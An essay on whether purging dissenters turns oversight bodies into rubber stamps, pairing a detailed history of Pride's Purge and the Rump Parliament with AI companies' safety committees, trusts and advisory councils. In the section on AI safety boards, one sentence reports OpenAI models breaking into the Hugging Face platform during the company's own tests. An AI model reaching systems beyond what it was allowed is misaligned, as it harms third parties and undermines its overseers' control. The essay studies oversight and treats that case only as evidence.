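# Pride's Purge and AI Safety Boards: Does Removing Dissenters Turn Overseers into Rubber Stamps?

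## The claim and the bodies it compares

On 5 December 1648, after six years of intermittent civil war, the English House of Commons voted to continue negotiating peace with the defeated king, Charles I. The next morning, soldiers of Parliament's own New Model Army, by then the strongest force in the country, stood on the stairs to the chamber with a list and kept out members who had supported the talks (Larminie 2018, *No deal*). This exclusion is known as Pride's Purge, after the colonel in command. The remaining members, whom historians call the Rump Parliament, put the king on trial.

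Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set up boards and committees to check their decisions about safety, and the members of these bodies can lose their seats, as MPs did in 1648. The comparison rests on the general claim that when members who object are removed from such a body, those who stay will approve whatever comes before them. The events of 1648 cannot settle that claim alone. Larminie, writing about the parliamentary crisis over Britain's exit from the European Union, cautioned that no historical parallel is exact. One difference here is that soldiers kept MPs out of Parliament in 1648, and AI companies have no soldiers.

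An oversight body is a group with a formal right to review, delay or forbid what a more powerful actor, the overseen party, wants to do. The overseen party was the army in 1648 and is a company or its chief executive today. A dissenter is a member of the body who votes or argues against what the overseen party wants.

### The claim in four steps

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold.

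1. **The overseen party removes members because they dissent.** Members also leave because their terms end, because they have a conflict of interest or because they have behaved badly. One check is whether supporters who did the same things kept their seats.
2. **The remaining members stop blocking things.** Showing this takes a comparison of the body's conduct before and after. A committee that refused nothing in its first five years has not turned into a rubber stamp in its sixth.
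3. **They stop because of the removal.** An actor strong enough to expel members may also be strong enough to frighten or ignore a body that it has left whole.
4. **The effect lasts.** Old members may come back, new ones may object in their turn, and the survivors may fall out with the overseen party over some later matter.

The motive for the purge is not in much doubt. Woolrych writes in *Pride's Purge*, an encyclopedia entry, that its purpose was to prevent a treaty the army considered unsafe and unjust. The reasons for departures from company boards are seldom as clear.

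Cause is harder to establish, because removing dissenters can change decisions either by shifting the vote count or by frightening the members who remain. Suppose a committee of nine votes five to four against releasing a product. If the company removes two of the five, the remaining seven approve the release by four to three, and nobody has changed their mind. The seven may still refuse another proposal that most of them dislike. The committee will approve everything only if the survivors start voting against their own judgement or the company keeps removing people as new disagreements come up. Individual votes help to distinguish the two causes. If only the count has shifted, each survivor votes as before, while frightened members change their votes on the same sort of question.

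An overseen party may also propose bolder plans once its opponents are gone, so the number of refusals could stay the same even as review weakens.

### How to recognise a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an oversight body that approves whatever the party it oversees puts forward, regardless of merit. Outsiders cannot read members' minds, so the test has to rely on observable evidence. The most direct evidence is whether the body ever blocks or changes something the overseen party strongly wants. Recorded disagreement also counts, such as split votes, written dissents or public objections. So does what happens after the body opposes the party, including whether the party complies and whether members keep their seats, powers and access to information.

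A run of unanimous approvals proves nothing by itself, because the proposals may have been sound, or the overseen party may have altered or dropped the weak ones before anyone voted. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, shows how much a final tally can leave out. In 2025 it approved all 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance and modified the proposed orders in eight of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). But the government normally submits a draft at least a week before the final application. The count based on drafts, which also includes physical searches, is 257 applications. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. It therefore changed or refused 39% of applications counted from the drafts, compared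 with about 3% of the final applications.

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a staff lawyer reviews the draft application, often telephones the government with questions and writes up any weaknesses for the judge. After hearing the judge's preliminary view, the government can amend the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop the matter. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of the court's inquiries or actions. Walton conceded that whether the court alone caused a given change can be a matter of judgement. He also pointed out that judges turned down only five of 13,593 wiretap applications in ordinary criminal cases between 2008 and 2012. A very high approval rate therefore does not show whether a court is captive or whether applicants have learned to satisfy it.

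Parliaments pose the same difficulty. *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* (Russell, Gover and Wollter, 2016) analyses 4,361 amendments to 12 British government bills and draws on more than 120 interviews. It argues that the usual picture of a weak Parliament overlooks its influence before and after a bill's formal passage.

Equally, a change to a bill is not always a sign of independence. A researcher writing in The Conversation compared 837 bills from Russia's president and government with the laws they became between 2008 and 2013, and found that texts did change in the lower house. But ministries that disagree with one another may use even a docile legislature to rewrite a bill, so a text can change without any legislator resisting the government.

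AI companies' boards leave similar gaps in the record. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held a model up on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the testimony. A count of formal decisions would miss those other delays. It would also miss a release that the company drops by itself. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, citing safety concerns. One cannot tell from the outcome alone whether managers in such a case are applying their own standards or expecting a refusal.

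A single refusal on an important matter, if the party being overseen obeys it, therefore shows that a body was not a rubber stamp at that moment. Approvals, however many, do not show that it was one unless outsiders also know what the proposals contained and what happened to them before they were approved.

### Removal, withdrawal and deterrence

Removal means expelling a member, voting them out, declining to reappoint them or pressing them to resign. Worden (1974) estimates in *Membership, attendance and allegiance* that soldiers forcibly kept about 110 members out of the Commons in December 1648. Other accounts give much larger numbers. UK Parliament's *Pride's Purge, 'the Rump' and regicide* counts 45 members arrested and a further 186 excluded. Part of the gap may come from who is counted, since Larminie's larger group includes both members whom the soldiers turned away and members too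 intimidated to try to enter.

The MPs who never tried to enter belong under withdrawal, which covers members who stop attending, or leave in protest or fear, though nobody has removed them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a modern case at Axon, a company that makes Tasers and other police equipment. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon had expelled nobody, but the resignations effectively ended the board. Resigning in protest may embarrass a company, but it also leaves fewer critics on the board.

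Deterrence affects the members who stay, because they vote differently for fear of removal. A director might think that a product needs another month of testing, remember that a colleague lost her seat after asking for the same thing, and vote to release it. On paper that vote looks the same as a sincere one, which makes deterrence the hardest of these effects to observe. To guard against it, Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. They also recommend that a company should not be able to remove anyone for the substance of their decisions, though neither rule would help a board whose members resign.

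### Safety boards at AI developers

Many of these decisions are about model releases. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and a company releases it by making it available to people outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, during which the company contains a model in a closed test environment, from internal deployment and external deployment. Schuett and colleagues count the release decision among the most important points for intervention, since a company can still stop if it cannot reduce the risks to an acceptable level. A release also gives anyone studying oversight a dated yes or no to examine. But danger can arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during the company's own tests, which a committee that voted only on releases would not have voted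 on.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, US companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty to balance leaves directors a good deal of discretion, so it matters who they are and who can replace them.

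Some safety boards are committees of a board of directors with the power to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that corporate law require a board-level safety committee at AI startups generally. A committee that can stop releases is most plainly a rubber stamp if it never uses that power, whatever the company proposes.

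Other bodies sit outside the board of directors and choose who serves on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It influences individual releases only indirectly. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit mandate for the company to defer even to its board on such day-to-day questions. Trustees of this kind would be acting as a rubber stamp if they habitually elected whichever directors the company's managers preferred.

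Advisory councils have no vote. OpenAI announced a council on users' mental health in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) and wrote that the company remained responsible for its decisions. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarised in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI shelved the feature in March after objections from staff, advisers and investors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Because so many people objected, nobody can credit the council alone for the change. Advisers do have some leverage, and Schuett and colleagues mention publishing their advice and threatening to resign. The fair test for a council without a vote is whether it objects when it has reason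 to, and whether the company's plans ever change afterwards.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The history of the Rump follows one purged body for more than four years, including its later dealings with the army that purged it, so it can show whether the body became obedient and for how long. Because it is a single case, it cannot show how often purges lead to obedience, and armed force is a cruder way to remove dissenters than a board vote.

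Formal models make the reasoning exact, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about members' motives. In an experiment, a researcher can remove the dissenter from some groups but not others, and so test whether the removal causes any difference between them. However, the participants are usually strangers with little at stake and no seat to lose.

Voting records from courts, company boards and public committees cover many decisions, sometimes enough to compare how a member voted before and after a colleague left. They show the final vote but leave out whatever the participants settled earlier.

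Reports from inside OpenAI come closest to this situation, but they are few, and many come from people who took a side. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies do not have to disclose much about their governance, so outsiders have little to check these reports against.

Charters, bylaws and share filings set out who may appoint and remove whom. A reader can use them to work out where the threat of removal could deter members from dissenting, but not whether it has deterred anyone. Stokel-Walker similarly distinguishes between having the legal right to intervene and actually intervening.

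## The purge of December 1648 and the trial it made possible

### What each side wanted

Parliament won the first English civil war in 1646 but had trouble controlling its own army. Roberts writes in *6 December, 1648* that Protestant zeal moved many of the New Model Army's officers and troopers to seek further reform of the church, while others wanted to reform the state. Most members of the Commons were more cautious about both. Charles I, though a prisoner, exploited these differences. He promised the Scots a Presbyterian church in England in return for military help, which led to a second civil war in 1648 that he also lost.

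That autumn, commissioners from both Houses negotiated with the king at Newport on the Isle of Wight. Most of the Commons wanted a treaty to end the wars but did not necessarily trust him. Larminie points out that William Pierrepont and Sir John Evelyn, two of the treaty's leading supporters, had pressed for a settlement on their own terms. In late November members voted against various clauses but still voted to keep negotiating.

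The king wanted his throne back and, according to the historian Kelsey, was still hoping during the talks that Catholic forces from Ireland would invade. When advisers urged him to escape at the end of November, he refused, partly because he believed the army needed him alive while his heir was out of its reach.

The army officers wanted the talks to stop and the king to answer for the bloodshed. Their chief planner, Henry Ireton, was the army's commissary-general and an MP. Farr (2006), in *Purge, 1648*, argues that Ireton had learned from experience that no settlement with Charles was possible. In early November he was still prepared to wait, since he expected the treaty to fail and turn more MPs against the king, but he thought the army would eventually have to act against Parliament. The soldiers also had a simpler grievance, since Parliament owed them a great deal of back pay.

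### From the Remonstrance to the vote of 5 December

On 20 November the Commons received the Remonstrance, a long manifesto Ireton had written for the army. It called on members to abandon the treaty and settle the kingdom "without, and against, the King". It also demanded that Charles face justice as the chief author of the wars and that the sitting Parliament soon end. It did not clearly demand Charles's death. Kelsey considers the document deliberately ambiguous, because Ireton allowed that a court should acquit the king if he could show his innocence.

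The Commons referred the request for back pay to a committee and carried on with the treaty. In the days before the purge, the House openly objected to the army's actions, and the army ignored it. Rushworth gives a day-by-day account in *Proceedings in Parliament*. As secretary to the army's commander, Lord Fairfax, he was well informed but hardly neutral. On 1 December the House told Fairfax not to bring his troops any nearer to London. The next day he marched in several regiments and took up quarters at Whitehall, a short walk from Parliament. Soldiers had meanwhile moved the king from the Isle of Wight to Hurst Castle on the mainland, and on 4 December the House voted that they had done this without its advice or consent.

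Members sat through the night of 4 December and voted the next morning. The House of Commons Journal records a vote of 129 to 83 on whether to put the question at all, a step opponents could use to stop a motion before the House decided it. The motion itself, that the king's answers were a ground for settling the peace, then passed without a recorded count. Historians usually give 129 to 83 as the result of the vote to continue with the treaty. That first vote is still the best measure of the two sides' strength. The clerk wrote down only the totals and the names of the tellers, who counted the votes, so the entry does not show how other members voted.

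The House then sent seven members to see Fairfax and his officers that afternoon, in the hope of staying on good terms with them.

### Why the army purged Parliament instead of dissolving it

Ireton had meant to dissolve Parliament. According to Woolrych, friendly members persuaded him to purge it instead and promised that it would soon dissolve itself. Woolrych does not give their arguments, but the advantages to the army are fairly clear from what the purged House did over the following weeks.

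One reason for the army to keep the House was money. On 14 December the House told a committee to work out with Fairfax how to collect six months of taxes for the soldiers' pay. The army could take money by force, and on 8 December its men had removed more than £20,000 from a treasury at Weavers' Hall in the City of London. But Fairfax had to write to the Lord Mayor to justify that seizure and promise repayment, while taxes voted by Parliament needed less justification.

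The House could also give legal cover to what the army had already done. According to the House of Commons Journal, on 13 December it ordered Fairfax to keep the king in safe custody, nine days after the unpurged House had disowned the king's seizure. It repealed a recent county militia law, which members now called a design to destroy the army. It also barred from City office anyone who had signed a petition for a personal treaty with the king. The City's representatives complained that nearly all the old common councilmen had signed and that they could not find enough others to serve.

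Colonel Edmund Ludlow, an MP who supported the purge, also cared about legal form, up to a point. In memoirs written many years later and quoted by Larminie, he held "a good cause and a good sword to be a good authority". He believed that only punishing the king would appease God for the blood shed in the wars. Yet he also argued that only excluding the members who obstructed this would achieve it "in so regular a way". If the army had dissolved Parliament, no House would have been left to pass a law for the trial.

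The radical John Lilburne denied that the people had ever authorised Colonel Pride to choose them a Parliament. He made the argument in *The legall fundamentall liberties of the people of England*, a pamphlet he wrote as a prisoner in the Tower in June 1649 and addressed to the Speaker of the few members whom Pride had "thought convenient to leave sitting at Westminster".

### The list at the door

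On the morning of 6 December, Pride's infantry and a cavalry regiment replaced the London militia as Parliament's guard. The army had drawn up Pride's list overnight. Lord Grey of Groby, an MP who knew the members by sight better than Pride did, stood beside him and helped to sort them. Soldiers arrested the loudest protesters and turned a larger number away. They held the prisoners overnight in an eating-house called Hell, then moved them to two inns in the Strand.

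The members inside sent the Commons' serjeant to fetch their colleagues. According to the House of Commons Journal, an officer told him that he could not release them until he received his own orders. The House then asked its committee to negotiate with Fairfax for their release. More members were shut out on 7 December, on the ground that the House was about to discuss their case and they should not judge it themselves.

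Meanwhile a party of officers had delivered the army's demands, which targeted members for how they had voted as well as for alleged misconduct. In Rushworth's summary, the officers accused certain members of treason in 1647 and of helping to invite the Scots to invade, and they wanted the House to exclude the ninety or so who had voted against declaring the invaders enemies. They also asked every faithful member to clear himself publicly of any part in a series of votes, including the one of 5 December, and wanted the House to suspend or exclude anyone who could not.

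But its list did not exactly match the majority of 5 December. Pierrepont, who had led the case for the treaty, was not arrested. Larminie suggests that he may still have been travelling back from army headquarters, but the Journal records him reporting to the House in person on 6 December, so the soldiers either let him through or missed him. He had many friends in the army, but Nathaniel Fiennes had the same friends and was still briefly held.

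### Counting the missing members

The published totals vary partly because the evidence is poor. *Members excluded at Pride's Purge, December 1648* (2023), an appendix in the History of Parliament's volumes on the Commons, explains that the army's lists have not survived. Writers hostile to the soldiers compiled the lists printed at the time, and hindsight and political calculation influenced some lists from 1659–60. The appendix compares its total of 209 with the 231 in David Underdown's book *Pride's Purge* (1971).

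| Number of members | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | UK Parliament | Arrested |
| About 110 | *Membership, attendance and allegiance* | Forcibly kept out of the House |
| 209 | *Members excluded at Pride's Purge, December 1648* | Imprisoned or "secluded", which in most cases means physically kept out |
| 231 | Underdown | Arrested or excluded (45 plus 186) |
| About 270, of some 470 qualified to sit | *Membership, attendance and allegiance* | Permanently gone, whether by force or not |
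| Nearly 100 | *Membership, attendance and allegiance* | Absent for a time, returning in or after February 1649 |

Definitions explain only some of these differences. Worden's 110 and the History of Parliament's 209 both mainly count MPs whom soldiers physically stopped, so they must rest on different accounts of what happened to particular MPs.

The last two rows add up to nearly 370 absent members. If soldiers kept out only 110, then about 260 others stayed away without being blocked, more than twice as many. Some disliked what the army had done, and others suspected that trying to get in would be useless or dangerous. The purge did not cause all of these absences, since Worden notes that some members had long since stopped attending regularly, out of disillusionment or old age. The History of Parliament, however, counts 209 members kept out by soldiers, which would leave only about 160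 who stayed away of their own accord.

Either way, far fewer members voted after the purge. On 5 December, 212 members voted in the division, while the House of Commons Journal records 51 voting on 20 December. Even if all 51 had opposed the treaty on 5 December, at least 32 of its 83 opponents did not vote on 20 December. Some may have been away for ordinary reasons, but the army had clearly not brought all the treaty's opponents into regular attendance.

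Low turnout at a single vote can exaggerate how many members the House lost. Worden argues in *The limits of revolution* (2010) that well over a hundred members took their seats at some point between the purge and the execution, and that not all of them were radicals. The House sometimes struggled to reach its quorum, the minimum attendance for its decisions to count, as it often had before the purge.

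### The House reverses itself

On 13 December the purged House restored its earlier ban on dealings with the king, which made it treason to approach him without permission. It also condemned each of the votes that had led to the treaty. It resolved that the vote of 5 December was "highly dishonourable to the Parliament, and destructive to the Peace of the Kingdom". The clerk recorded no count. Roberts (2023), in *Dissenters to the 5 December 1648 Vote to continue negotiations*, describes this resolution as declaring the vote null and void.

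The House also set up a committee that day under John Lisle, who had been a teller against the treaty on 5 December. Five days later it instructed the committee to draft a declaration of dissent. Members who made this declaration were dissenting from the old majority's vote for the treaty, and so siding with the army. Rushworth reports that on 18 December the House debated whether any member might have "free Liberty to dissent" from that vote. Soon, however, members had to make the declaration before they could go on sitting.

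This was close to what the officers had asked for on 6 December. The House itself was now to check what members would put their names to, after soldiers had checked them against a list. The new check worked unevenly at first. Seven members declared their dissent on 25 December, but nearly forty of those who sat at some point before the execution neither made the declaration nor joined the moves against the king. Several of them came once or twice and then left. Pierrepont also made only one or two recorded appearances after the purge and never came back.

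Historians have treated how quickly members signed the dissent as a measure of their enthusiasm for the revolution. Roberts adds that the trial and execution put more pressure on members to decide where they stood, so they could have signed out of fear as easily as conviction. The record is also damaged, because in February 1660 the Commons ordered clerks to score out the votes on the dissent. The House of Commons Journal for 18 December still has a gap with a note in the margin, and historians have reconstructed the names from traces in the draft Journal and from other lists.

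The excluded members argued in a printed *Solemn Protestation* that everything the Commons had done since 6 December was void, and would remain so while the army kept them out by force. On 15 December both Houses called the paper false, scandalous and seditious. They barred anyone who had helped produce it from public office and from Parliament, and required absent members to disown it when they returned.

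William Prynne and Clement Walker, who had long attacked the army in print, were still prisoners in late January 1649. They published their own *Declaration and Protestation* about their treatment and later denounced the purge's consequences.

The members who remained asked Fairfax more than once to release their detained colleagues or charge them. On 20 December they learned he had replied that he would answer in due course and that the House should not trouble to send again. They voted 32 to 19 to send again. Lord Grey, who had picked out members for Pride at the door, was a teller for those against. Sir Richard Lucy, a teller for the other side in an earlier division on the same question, made no other recorded appearance before the execution.

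Fairfax freed sixteen prisoners without charge that same day and allowed them to return to their seats. The House spent most of 25 December debating whether to readmit the excluded members in general, and could not agree. It was willing to oppose the army on this point, but the army still decided who went free.

### The Lords refuse and the Commons act alone

On 23 December the Commons named a committee of 38 to consider how to proceed against the king. Its members may not yet have been set on a trial. Kelsey notes that two lawyers known to oppose the purge headed the list, although both were absent, and that some suspected the move was meant to pressure Charles. The Earl of Denbigh went to Windsor, where the army now held the king, to offer him terms. Charles refused to receive him, and the mood in Westminster hardened. On 1 January 1649 the Commons passed an ordinance, a law made without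 the king's assent, to set up a High Court of Justice to try him.

An ordinance still needed the agreement of the House of Lords, which soldiers had not purged, though few peers still attended. On 2 January, with twelve peers present, the Lords rejected both the ordinance and a resolution that a king who makes war on Parliament commits treason. The House of Lords Journal records no one against the decision. The Lords then adjourned for a week. They had promised to send an answer by their own messengers, but according to the House of Commons Journal, the Commons sent two members to the Lords' clerk on 3 January to find out what had happened.

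The Commons responded on 4 January. With the doors shut and members forbidden to leave, fourteen of them, including Ireton and his fellow officer Oliver Cromwell, the army's lieutenant-general, withdrew to draft two questions for the House. According to the House of Commons Journal, the House then declared that the people are, under God, the source of all just power. It also declared that the Commons, as the people's elected representatives, held supreme power in the nation, and that whatever they enacted was law even if the king and the Lords did not consent. More than half of the House's members were absent when it passed these resolutions. Two days later it passed the act for the trial on its own authority.

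Unlike the purged Commons, the Lords refused to approve the king's trial. Nobody expelled them for it that day, but their refusal failed to stop the trial because the Commons, backed by the army, no longer treated the Lords' consent as necessary.

### The High Court and the execution

The Commons chose the king's judges, called commissioners. The usual figures are 135 commissioners named and 59 who signed the death warrant, though UK Parliament's account gives 159 and 57. Many commissioners never took part. Kelsey finds 58 at the meeting of 15 January, 21 more than on 13 January and the most since the court opened a week earlier.

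Even this selected group argued. The prosecutor, John Cooke, prepared a charge that apparently covered Charles's whole reign, including a naval failure at La Rochelle in 1628. The judges sent it back on 15 January and again on 17 January, and settled on a shorter one that focused on the king's part in the fighting of the first civil war. They gave him between nine and twelve chances to plead, but he would not recognise the court. The act allowed them to treat his refusal to plead as a confession. On 23 January most of them decided to hear witnesses anyway, although Kelsey thinks it very likely that they had already read the evidence more than once.

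Kelsey concludes that most of the judges were delaying and wanted the king to survive. Kelsey acknowledges that the case is circumstantial, since little direct record of their discussions remains. Judges who had already decided on death might also have wanted the proceedings to look fair. The army's officers were divided too, so caution did not amount to defying the army. On 22 January Major Francis White warned Fairfax that killing Charles would only pass his claim to a son who was free and could do more harm.

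Despite the delays, the court found Charles guilty, and he was executed outside the Banqueting House in Whitehall on 30 January 1649.

### How many removals the army needed

On 5 December, members voted by 129 to 83 to put the question. The vote would have failed if 47 of the 129 had stayed away. Removing only the 45 members who were arrested would not have changed the result, because even if all of them had voted with the majority, it would still have won by 84 to 83.

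By all the historians' counts, the army kept out far more than the 47 members it needed to remove to win one vote. One possible reason is that more than 250 qualified members had not voted on 5 December, and enough of them might have turned up later to restore the majority for the treaty.

On 13 December, within a week of the purge, the House reversed its decision, as the army wanted. Nobody needed to change their mind, because the 83 who had opposed the treaty all along could have carried the new resolutions by themselves. Fear may have influenced some of the members who stayed, but the change in numbers was enough to explain the result.

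## Whether the Rump Parliament obeyed the army, 1649–1660

The House that overturned the treaty vote kept its narrow membership for about eight weeks. On 29 January 1649, the day before the king's execution, it resolved again that members who had supported the treaty in the vote of 5 December should never sit again. On 1 February it gave way and let them return if they admitted their error and registered their dissent from the vote, as Worden explains in *Moderation and conformity* (1974), a chapter of his book on the Rump. Thirty or more members dissented that day, and at least forty others had probably done so by 22 February.

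The terms were generous, since members gave up little by disowning the old vote once Charles was dead and nobody could make a treaty with him. According to the House of Commons Journal, on 28 February the House admitted a Mr Burrell, who had missed the vote on 5 December but said he disapproved of it. It also excused seven members who had not registered their dissent in time for the 1 March deadline, including an army colonel, Fleetwood.

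The House needed more members. Little (2019), in *Crashing out of Monarchy*, puts attendance in the weeks after the purge at only about 70. He counts no more than 40 committed republicans among them, not all of whom supported the army. The House's leaders knew that people doubted its right to govern, so they tried to coax old colleagues back. Those who returned included Sir Henry Vane and Sir Arthur Hesilrige, republicans who had opposed the execution and criticised the army. The February concession brought in more moderate members, who wanted to limit the army's power and opposed radical change in church and state. Little estimates that the House then had around 200 members, about a quarter of whom attended at any one time.

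According to *Membership, attendance and allegiance*, about 213 people sat in the Rump at some point up to 1653, including nine who won by-elections. Counting those nine and the members who returned from February 1649 onward, about half of the total had taken no part in cancelling the treaty or setting up the king's trial.

Ireton, who had planned the purge, soon found that he could not count on a majority. On 2 February he and the republican Henry Marten acted as tellers against an act to put off part of the law courts' winter term, and their side lost by 43 votes to 26, according to the House of Commons Journal. The choice of a Council of State later that month mattered more, since the council was to run the government from day to day. Massarella (1977), in *The Politics of the Army 1647-1660*, reports that the House rejected both Ireton and Thomas Harrison, another officer behind the purge.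 Massarella calls this a snub, though Ireton's wish for a strong council may also have counted against him. Cromwell and Fairfax did get seats, and the army accepted the result quietly.

### What the army asked for and what it got

For the first few months the officers asked for little that the House was likely to refuse. On 2 March 1649 they presented a petition that was mostly about the soldiers' material grievances, and the Speaker praised it as "modest and discreet". Massarella finds that both sides wanted to be seen working together, and that the army's leaders were determined not to cause trouble for a new and unpopular government. Their agreement in 1649 is therefore poor evidence that the House was obeying the army.

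The Rump's obedience was tested once the army had won its wars. Cromwell beat the Scots at Dunbar in September 1650 and Charles I's heir at Worcester a year later. According to Worden's *Reform and reaction, September 1651–May 1652* (1974), Cromwell came back to Westminster wanting the Rump to dissolve and make way for a new parliament. He also wanted a pardon for former enemies to widen the government's support, law reform, and encouragement for the godly. He was at least partly frustrated in all these aims.

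Of the army's demands, the House did most to meet the one for pay. It kept raising taxes for the soldiers while the army grew from 47,000 men to 70,000, an estimate by the historian Charles Firth that Wood repeats in *Tension between the Rump and the army 1649-53*, a short survey essay. By 1650 the government was more than £700,000 short, about half its annual income. Wood describes a circle in which taxes for the army made the House more unpopular and so more in need of the army's protection. Yet the soldiers never felt secure about their pay. In August 1652 the officers were still asking for arrears, and Wood writes that Cromwell suspected members of letting the army become hated so that they could one day disband it.

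**Law reform.** The officers, like many others, thought the courts slow and expensive and the lawyers greedy. The day after Dunbar, Cromwell wrote to the Speaker urging the House to "reform the abuses of all professions". In *Dunbar to Worcester* (1974), Worden dates the Rump's most important concessions to reformers to that autumn, but adds that a reaction quickly followed. The House did allow English to replace French and Latin in legal proceedings, and it eased the law on debtors. At the end of 1651 it turned to a commission under the lawyer Matthew Hale, which favoured more county courts and land registers so that people could settle cases locally. Most of the proposals failed. According to Wood, only three bills on law reform reached the committee stage. He cites Underdown's count of 44 lawyers among the members, enough to block a bill when fewer than 100 people were present.

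Members could move fast on matters they cared about, so slowness and overwork don't fully explain this. On 9 October 1651 they passed the Navigation Act, which required importers to bring goods directly from the country of origin in English ships or that country's own. In *Conflict and confrontation, May–December 1652* (1974), Worden finds no sign that any member opposed it, and contrasts its smooth passage with the trouble social reformers were having at the same time.

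**Religion.** Pamphleteers hostile to the new regime, quoted in Worden's *Puritans and politicians* (1974), depicted the purged House as the army's mere tool and expected it to tolerate every heresy and abolish tithes, the compulsory payments that supported the clergy. The House did repeal the law that compelled people to attend church, in 1650, but it kept public funding for ministers. In August 1649 it had come close to setting up a national church on Presbyterian lines, which many soldiers would have hated. Little says that the proposal lost narrowly, and Wood says that only the Speaker's vote stopped it. In 1653 the House upset the generals by declining to renew the commissions for spreading the gospel in Wales and the north. Liberty of conscience mattered more to Cromwell than almost anything else, and Worden's lecture *Oliver Cromwell and Parliament* (2013) says that he lost on this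 issue.

The Rump passed an act of pardon and oblivion in 1652. Several senior officers, including John Lambert, complained that it left out too many people and gave the defeated royalists too little protection.

**New elections.** Members had promised the army in 1648 that they would dissolve Parliament early, but they did not. In January 1650 the House considered a plan to keep all its sitting members and recruit new ones. In 1651 it agreed with the army to dissolve, but not until 3 November 1654. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 7* records that on 13 August 1652 officers led by Commissary-General Whalley brought a long petition to the door of the House. They asked for reform of the church and the law, and for rules restricting future parliaments to pious men loyal to the commonwealth.

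The House could hardly have risked stopping the soldiers' pay. It gave the army some of what it wanted on its other demands, but delayed or refused a great deal. A committee that approves the budget of the body it oversees but blocks most of that body's programme is not a rubber stamp, even if it is slow and partly self-interested.

### The expulsion of April 1653

Worden's introduction to *The Rump Parliament 1648–53* (1974) describes how Cromwell expelled the Rump by force in April 1653. On the evening of 19 April he met leading MPs and officers at his lodgings in Whitehall. The House meant to pass a bill on parliamentary elections the next morning, and the army strongly opposed it. Cromwell thought he had persuaded the most influential members to delay the bill until they had talked again. In the morning he heard that the House was pressing on with it, so he went to Westminster, posted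 musketeers at the door and took his seat, as he was still a member. He listened for a while, but as the House was about to vote he got up, paced the floor and insulted the members. When they protested, the musketeers came in and cleared the chamber.

The bill has apparently not survived, and historians disagree about what it would have done. The usual view was that the sitting members planned to keep their seats and hold elections only for the vacant ones, and that Cromwell was stopping a clique from perpetuating itself. Worden argues in *The army apologias* (1974) that the bill provided for completely fresh elections, and that Cromwell in any case objected to it for a different reason. The army's accusations that members meant to keep their seats were brief, vague and unofficial, and its spokesmen later retreated from them. The few surviving statements by members support the view that the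 bill provided for fresh elections.

A real difficulty with Worden's case is that the expelled members did not loudly deny the charge, though they had every reason to if it was false. David Masson, Milton's Victorian biographer, took their failure to rebut it as a sign of guilt. In the conclusion to *The Rump Parliament 1648–53*, Worden calls this argument impressive but replies that members of the Rump left very few papers about anything, so any denials may simply not have survived.

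Cromwell had demanded elections for years, and Worden's lecture explains his objection to the bill by its rules on who could stand. The bill barred royalists but not the sort of members whom the army had purged in 1648, and Cromwell expected voters to elect such men again. Elton (1974), in *Skilful satyr*, a review of the book, accepted that the bill was for new elections but left Cromwell's motive open. Cromwell may have misunderstood the bill until too late and then let false stories spread, or he may have wanted an excuse to bring in a government of the godly.

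The disagreement matters a good deal for Cromwell's reputation but less for whether the Rump obeyed the army. If members were planning to keep their seats, they were defying the army's demand that they leave. If they were planning fresh elections, they were about to undo the purge by election. Either way, they pressed ahead against the army's known wishes, a little over four years after soldiers had forcibly removed their colleagues.

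### An assembly chosen by the officers

The army now tried choosing the members itself, which should have made this assembly the easiest body in this history for it to manage. Cromwell and his council of officers picked nearly 150 men, some on the advice of local churches, and summoned them by a warrant of 6 June 1653 that described them as "fearing God and of approved fidelity and honesty". Larminie's *The ‘Barebones Parliament’* describes the members, who included several high-ranking officers. Between 120 and 130 actually assembled, from 4 July. The assembly became known as the Barebones Parliament after Praise-God Barbon, a leatherseller and lay preacher who sat for London.

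The assembly lasted five months. Its members passed some laws, including one in August that introduced civil marriage, but they could not agree about tithes and a state-supported clergy. A list published at the time classed about half of them as supporters of the university-trained ministry and half as opponents. On 12 December the more conservative members resigned, which ended the assembly nearly eleven months early. Four days later Cromwell became lord protector under a constitution that army officers had written.

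How freely the members resigned is uncertain. Larminie attributes the resignation to irreconcilable differences, while Worden says that the army engineered the dissolution and counts it among Cromwell's uses of force against parliaments. In either case, the officers had chosen loyal and godly men for their commitment to the cause, and those men still disagreed about the church, including what to do about tithes.

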